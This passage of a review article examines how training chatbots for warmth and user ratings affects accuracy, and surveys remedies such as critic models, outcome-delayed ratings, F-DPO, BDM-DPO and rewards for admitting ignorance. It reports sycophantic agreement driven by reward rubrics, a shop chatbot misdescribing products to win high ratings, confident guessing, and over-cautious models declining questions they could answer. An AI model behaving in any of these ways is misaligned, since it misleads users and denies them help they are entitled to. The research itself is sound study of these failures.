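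Shi and colleagues also tested system prompts. When they used Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions to ask GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. Llama 8B's score rose slightly on TriviaQA but fell from 55% to 43% on multiple-choice medical questions. Like Ibrahim and colleagues' prompting test, this one involved no fine-tuning, so the instruction to be warm can evidently reduce accuracy by itself, though the affected subjects differ between models.

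Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to the questions and tested Llama and DeepSeek before and after task-matched training. With the emotional sentences, honesty on MASK rose by 5 to 24 points in every version. TriviaQA scores fell by 1 to 5 points, but the warm models didn't consistently lose more than the starting models. These results don't support the larger gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sad users, though they come from smaller models trained on different data.

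### Rewarding empathy

Both teams mainly trained models to imitate rewritten replies, but Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment with reinforcement learning. An AI judge scored Qwen2.5 7B's replies to emotional messages on how well the model understood the user's feelings, expressed care and responded to unspoken needs. The reward also included a length penalty and a general quality score, for which the judge assessed accuracy without a reference answer.

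After 500 steps, the model's score for empathetic counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%, and its MASK score fell from 26% to 20%. Most other scores hardly changed. This result resembles the trade-off that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, but it comes from one run of one model, without a control trained on the same messages for a different reward. Shi and colleagues' own objection that the change in training data may have caused some of the loss therefore applies here.

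To study rewards for social values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They had Claude Opus write a scoring rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". As a control, they used rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on the same messages with each rubric.

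After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. Training on the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training on its opposite for all 20 values, with the largest difference, 6 points, for supportiveness. For 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions. The wording of a rubric can therefore make a model more agreeable without anyone intending it, though the effect was modest even for values selected to produce it. An AI model applied all the rubrics, so it is unknown whether paid trainers with the same instructions would reward agreement as often.

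## Changes to training that aim to keep the style and reduce the errors

A chatbot can still make false statements after training because a trainer missed them, the training data favoured them, or optimisation strengthened a weak preference for them. Researchers have tested remedies for each cause. They usually counted errors and sometimes measured helpfulness, but rarely measured tone, so it is often unclear whether a remedy keeps the chatbot's style.

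### Evidence beside the answer

A trainer can check a claim faster with the source in front of her. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser, copy relevant passages and write an answer that cited them. Trainers could check many claims against the passages, which appeared beside each answer. People preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over those human demonstrators had written with the same browser, and 69% of the time over the highest-voted Reddit answers.

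DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) showed Google search results in a similar way. Its trainers separately judged whether a reply broke specific rules, so a likeable reply could still lose reward for breaking one. They found that the evidence supported Sparrow's replies to factual questions 78% of the time.

A supporting passage doesn't make an answer true, since the page may be wrong or the chatbot may have chosen the one page that agrees with it. The WebGPT researchers warned that a more capable model could pick whichever sources people find convincing. Showing evidence also didn't stop style from influencing the judgements. Singhal and colleagues' reward model, trained on WebGPT's comparisons, learned to strongly favour long answers.

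### A model that looks for mistakes

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in another model's answers. In one published example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and the function checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

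Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, to give the critic errors to learn from, and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique had to mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic. When the researchers left out the altered code, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and the critics were much worse.

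The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to review each answer. For inserted bugs, people preferred the model's critique to the contractor's more than 80% of the time, and the model found many more of the bugs. For ChatGPT's own errors, they preferred the model's critique 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries.

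CriticGPT also raised trivial objections and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. The researchers could reduce these false alarms by making it write shorter critiques, but it then missed more real bugs. Contractors who edited its critiques produced fewer false alarms than the model alone and found about as many bugs. A trainer who believes a false bug report may still mark down a correct answer.

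The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

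The 24% applies only to the answers that the critic flagged, not to all of the "flawless" data. The two percentages also seem to come from different sets of answers, because the check without critiques wasn't limited to flagged ones. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which answers the critic flagged, and some contractors may have accepted false criticisms. Still, the critic found hundreds of problems that the first reviewers had missed. But a person had to read every flag, and about three in four led to no substantial change.

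McAleese and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the corrected ratings because they considered it too expensive. They assumed that finding more errors would produce a better model, but pointed out that a critic can introduce consistent errors. These could be worse than the trainers' scattered mistakes, since a reward model can learn a consistent error and reinforcement learning can then amplify it.

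### Judging an answer after its consequences

Sources and critiques don't help much when a trainer rates advice before anyone knows how it turned out. This was the problem in the artificial shop of *Machine Bullshit*, where customers gave high ratings to a chatbot that had misdescribed the products. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the customer has talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, and learned whether the product has the required feature.

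During training, Llama 3.1 70B took the place of people. It acted as the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two interactions. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't improve its rating by raising false hopes. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 such comparisons for each type of advice.

Two hundred people then each tried one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. One version had learned from ratings given straight after the conversation and the other from ratings given after the simulated outcome. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its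 price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row is unusually good evidence that a chatbot can become more accurate without becoming less pleasant to talk to. The difference of 0.05 is tiny compared with the variation between people, which was about a point. A company that measured only first impressions would see almost no difference between the two chatbots.

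The method suits shopping because the outcome is easy to simulate. The program only has to look up whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would be harder to model. A user may never notice any consequence of a wrong date for the moon landing, so delaying the rating wouldn't help a trainer catch the error. Some benefit carried over to unrelated tests. On one collection of hallucination tests, average accuracy rose from 44% to 50% after the new training, compared with 43% after training on immediate ratings.

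### Demonstrations the model can support

*FLAME*, a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues, addresses the problem Schulman described, that demonstrations can contain facts the model lacks. The researchers separate factual requests from other requests. For the factual ones, they fine-tune the model on replies it generated itself, which are less likely to contain unfamiliar facts. For the rest, where tone and format matter more, they keep human-written replies. In the preference stage, they use separate rewards for following instructions and for factual accuracy.

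Based on the SimpleQA counts in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the supervised stage prevented about nine errors for each correct answer it lost. The model could answer very few of these questions to begin with, so the ratio could be worse on easier ones.

A model that learns only from its own replies can't learn from a correction that a trainer could have given it. Keeping human demonstrations for the other requests also doesn't remove the effects of tone that Shi and colleagues tried to control by matching the tone to the task.

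### Swapping a pair that rewards an error

A developer can also correct the trainers' comparisons. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, January 2026) describes F-DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that does this. The paper gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia, where a trainer might prefer a confident reply that names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the correct one-word answer, "Canberra".

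F-DPO gives each reply a label h, which is 0 if the reply is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. For every pair, the program calculates

Δh = h of the rejected reply − h of the chosen reply

For the Australian pair, Δh is 0 − 1 = −1. A negative value means that the trainer chose a false reply over a factual one, so the program swaps them. "Canberra" becomes the chosen reply and Δh becomes 1. If both replies are factual or both contain errors, Δh is 0 and the program keeps the trainer's choice.

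The second change is a margin, an extra distance that training must put between the two replies. Let m be the change in the log odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one since training began. Ordinary DPO uses the loss −log σ(βm), and F-DPO uses

loss = −log σ(β · (m − λΔh))

where the developer chooses λ. The researchers used λ = 100. Suppose that β = 0.1. At the start m is 0, so ordinary DPO has a loss of 0.69 on the Australian pair and F-DPO has a loss of 10. The strength of the adjustment is about twice as great with F-DPO, but the larger difference comes later. By the time m reaches 30, ordinary DPO has almost stopped adjusting the model on this pair, while F-DPO is still adjusting it at nearly full strength. The probability of "Canberra" can't exceed 100%, so most of this long push has to come from making the Sydney reply less likely.

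The researchers built 45,000 pairs of replies from a public collection of human and AI preferences. GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies, and a language model wrote more false ones by inserting two or three errors into correct answers. The researchers trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the hallucination rates of five of them on the researchers' own test set and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests.

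| Model | Own test: start | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: start | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

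On Chaduvula and colleagues' own test, ordinary DPO raised the error rate in five of the seven models, and F-DPO gave a lower rate than DPO in all seven. They write that F-DPO also consistently improved on the starting models, but Gemma 2 2B did slightly worse than its starting model. On AlpacaEval, the gains over the starting models mostly disappeared. Qwen3 8B, which had improved most on the first test, made more errors after F-DPO and became slightly less helpful, while the other models' helpfulness stayed the same or rose.

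GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could improve its grade by learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. The grader also let harmfulness affect its factuality scores. It gave one reply 1 out of 10 for encouraging illegal code-breaking, and gave a refusal a 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucinations may therefore be a rise in refusals of harmful requests. The multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA don't depend on this grader and still favour F-DPO. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO but fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

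The swap and the margin each lowered Qwen2.5 14B's hallucination rate on the first test, from 8.0% with ordinary DPO to 3.6% with only the swap and 3.2% with only the margin. Using both lowered it to 0.8%. The swap needs no change to the training method, so a developer who can label replies accurately could adopt it easily.

### Rewards that a program can check

Labels from a language model inherit its mistakes. If a question has a stored answer, a program can check the chatbot's answer against it during reinforcement learning. This provides the source of truth that OpenAI said the training lacked.

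This could work alongside a reward for style. In the earlier example of two replies about the moon landing, trainers preferred the assertive wrong one 60% of the time, and its score was 0.405 points higher. If a program subtracts one point for the wrong year, the correct reply leads by 0.595 points. With β = 0.1 and two equally likely replies at the start, the chatbot should then give the correct one more than 99% of the time. Optimisation amplifies the correct reply's lead just as it previously amplified the slight preference for the wrong one, and the style reward still applies to everything else in the reply.

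Many ordinary messages have no answer that a program could store and check replies against. A user may ask whether to leave a job, what a friend meant by a curt text, or whether a letter of condolence sounds too formal. A question about next year's rents will have an answer, but too late for training. Other replies can be checked only in part. If a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, a program can check the year but can't easily tell whether the child would follow the story.

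A program can partly check a long factual answer by splitting it into separate claims and searching for evidence about each, but it may fail to find support for a true claim about an obscure subject. A reward for making few unsupported claims also favours very short answers, so the developer has to reward useful content as well.

Even if every answer is checked correctly, a model can learn to guess when declining to answer earns no more reward than a wrong answer, as on benchmarks that don't penalize errors. Tülu 3's confident errors increased during a training stage with this kind of reward.

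### A limit on the preference margin

F-DPO makes training push harder on some comparisons. Huang and colleagues propose to make it stop sooner, because they blame confident errors on a loss that keeps rewarding a wider gap between the chosen and rejected replies. Their method, BDM-DPO, replaces the ordinary loss with

loss = −log σ(min(βm, M))

Once βm passes the limit M, widening the gap no longer lowers the loss, and training stops adjusting the model on that pair. The limit depends on how uncertain the starting model was:

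M = 3.8 · exp(−H/log V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's predictions. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token and at its maximum, log V, if all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. M therefore ranges from 3.8 at zero entropy to 1.4 at maximum entropy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these limits correspond to preferences of 98% and 80%, so in effect the method does not treat one trainer's choice as if every trainer would agree with it.

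In practice, the limit probably varies much less. The researchers describe an entropy of 1.65 as high, but with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, that would lower M only to 3.3. Most of the benefit may come from having any limit at all, and less from tying it to uncertainty.

The main test used the same ten-pass training of Mistral 7B that had increased confident errors with ordinary DPO. The table shows how many of the 22,267 questions the model answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence.

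| Passes | Ordinary DPO | BDM-DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 35.3% compares the two methods after eight passes, when ordinary DPO was at its worst. The model made 1,615 confident errors before any training with either method, so BDM-DPO mostly prevented new ones. Stopping ordinary DPO after one pass would have left 1,630, only slightly more than BDM-DPO left after eight.

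With the limit, accuracy in this experiment stayed at about 47.6% through all ten passes, whereas it had fallen with ordinary DPO. Scores on reasoning tests held steady or improved. Calibration still worsened, though less than with ordinary DPO, as the expected calibration error rose from 0.279 to 0.363. Results varied in shorter tests on other models. A version of Llama 3.1 8B made 94 confident errors with the limit, compared with 132 with DPO, but Qwen3 8B did not improve.

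Huang's and Chaduvula's teams measured different outcomes, so their seemingly opposite advice about the margin does not necessarily conflict. Prolonged training against false replies may reduce the number of errors but leave the model too sure of those that remain. Neither team tested a combination, such as swapped pairs with a limit on the margin.

### How much caution costs

The remaining remedy is to make the chatbot decline when it is unsure. OpenAI's second reason for ChatGPT's errors was that a more cautious model declined questions it could have answered correctly. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, 40 with 95% confidence and 20 each with 75%, 50% and 25% confidence. The table shows the effect of raising the confidence the model needs before it answers.

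| Answers only if confidence is at least | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| 50% | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| 75% | 53 | 7 | 40 |
| 95% | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Raising the threshold to 50% avoids 15 errors and loses five correct answers. The next step avoids ten errors and loses ten correct answers, and the last avoids five and loses 15. Each step loses more correct answers per error avoided, because the questions the model still answers are those it usually gets right.

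How many correct answers are lost when the model declines questions also depends on whether it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it declined 40 of the 100 questions at random, it would lose about 27 correct answers and avoid about 13 errors. If its confidence were accurate, the same number of refusals would lose 15 correct answers and avoid 25 errors.

Telling a model to be careful can work worse than having it refuse questions at random. When Huang and colleagues instructed Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty, it kept only 65.2% of its correct answers, while its confident errors fell by 5.6%. Random refusals on that scale would have removed about a third of both. The instruction mainly affected answers the model was already less sure of, so most of the confident errors remained. OpenAI's warning is accurate for this kind of caution, but training a model to recognize where its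 knowledge ends can remove more errors for each correct answer lost.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model one point for a correct answer, zero for declining to answer and minus one for a wrong answer. This matches the test-scoring rule with a one-point penalty, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely right than wrong. The training needs no separate estimate of the model's confidence.

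The training program has the model write a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If the group contains only wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, the admissions score above average and become more likely, but if most of the replies are correct, an admission scores below average and becomes less likely. If the reward instead counted admissions as wrong, the model would learn nothing from a group with no correct answers, since every reply would score the same.

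The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on four. This table gives the average results when the model was given no documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Demonstrations of correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Demonstrations with "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
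| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL lowered the original model's error rate by more than 32 percentage points and its rate of correct answers by about one point. Compared with training on the right-or-wrong reward, it produced 5.7 points fewer correct answers and 42.8 points fewer errors. A user would prefer the right-or-wrong version only if one correct answer helped more than seven or eight wrong answers hurt. The same training reduced correct answers more in Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

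The method in the third row resembles what Gekhman and colleagues did. Wei and colleagues asked the model each training question 256 times and used "I don't know" as the demonstration if it never answered correctly. This reduced errors but also eliminated over a third of the correct answers. The model also learned to decline questions in subjects where declining made no sense, such as school mathematics. The original model got 83% of those problems right, but the model trained on these demonstrations declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. TruthRL's model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. OpenAI's fear that teaching a model caution would make it too cautious was therefore justified for some training methods.

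Varying the reward for declining shows the trade-off in a trained model, though the results come from one test, on which the model could consult retrieved documents. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, a model with probability p of being right averages 2p − 1 points by answering. If declining earns a points, answering scores higher than declining only when 2p − 1 is more than a, so raising a is enough to make the threshold for answering stricter.

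| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The step from the first row to the second avoided 7.5 points of errors and lost only 1.1 points of correct answers. The next step avoided only 3.6 points of errors and lost 6.1 points of correct answers. About 63% of the additional refusals replaced correct answers, as expected if the model had started to decline questions that it had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. A medical service might accept that trade-off, but a user looking for ideas to check probably wouldn't.

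Wei and colleagues call the zero reward the best balance, but their main measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores refusals, just as that reward does. A different reward could score best on another measure. Their method's advantage over the others is more robust, since it held when they gave refusals a positive or negative value and when three different AI judges graded the answers. The main tests used short questions with reference answers and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and didn't measure whether people liked the replies.

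Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model when to decline a request. For each request, the model writes several replies and an AI judge scores them. If the replies score consistently well, the model learns mostly from the ordinary demonstration. If they score poorly or vary widely, the judge's feedback counts for more, and if they all score badly, the model learns to decline. The judge can supply instructions for a refusal that fits the request, so the model doesn't have to repeat a stock phrase. The researchers report fewer hallucinated replies and no loss in performance on the original task. However, the method can't correct an error that the judge also makes.

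The most useful reply in a conversation is often a partial one. If a chatbot can recall the year of the moon landing but not the third astronaut's name, it can give the year and admit that it can't supply the name. TruthRL's reward classifies the whole reply as correct, wrong or declined, so it can't give credit for each part. To train a chatbot to give partial answers, a developer would have to score each claim and each admission separately, which again requires a person or system that can check them.
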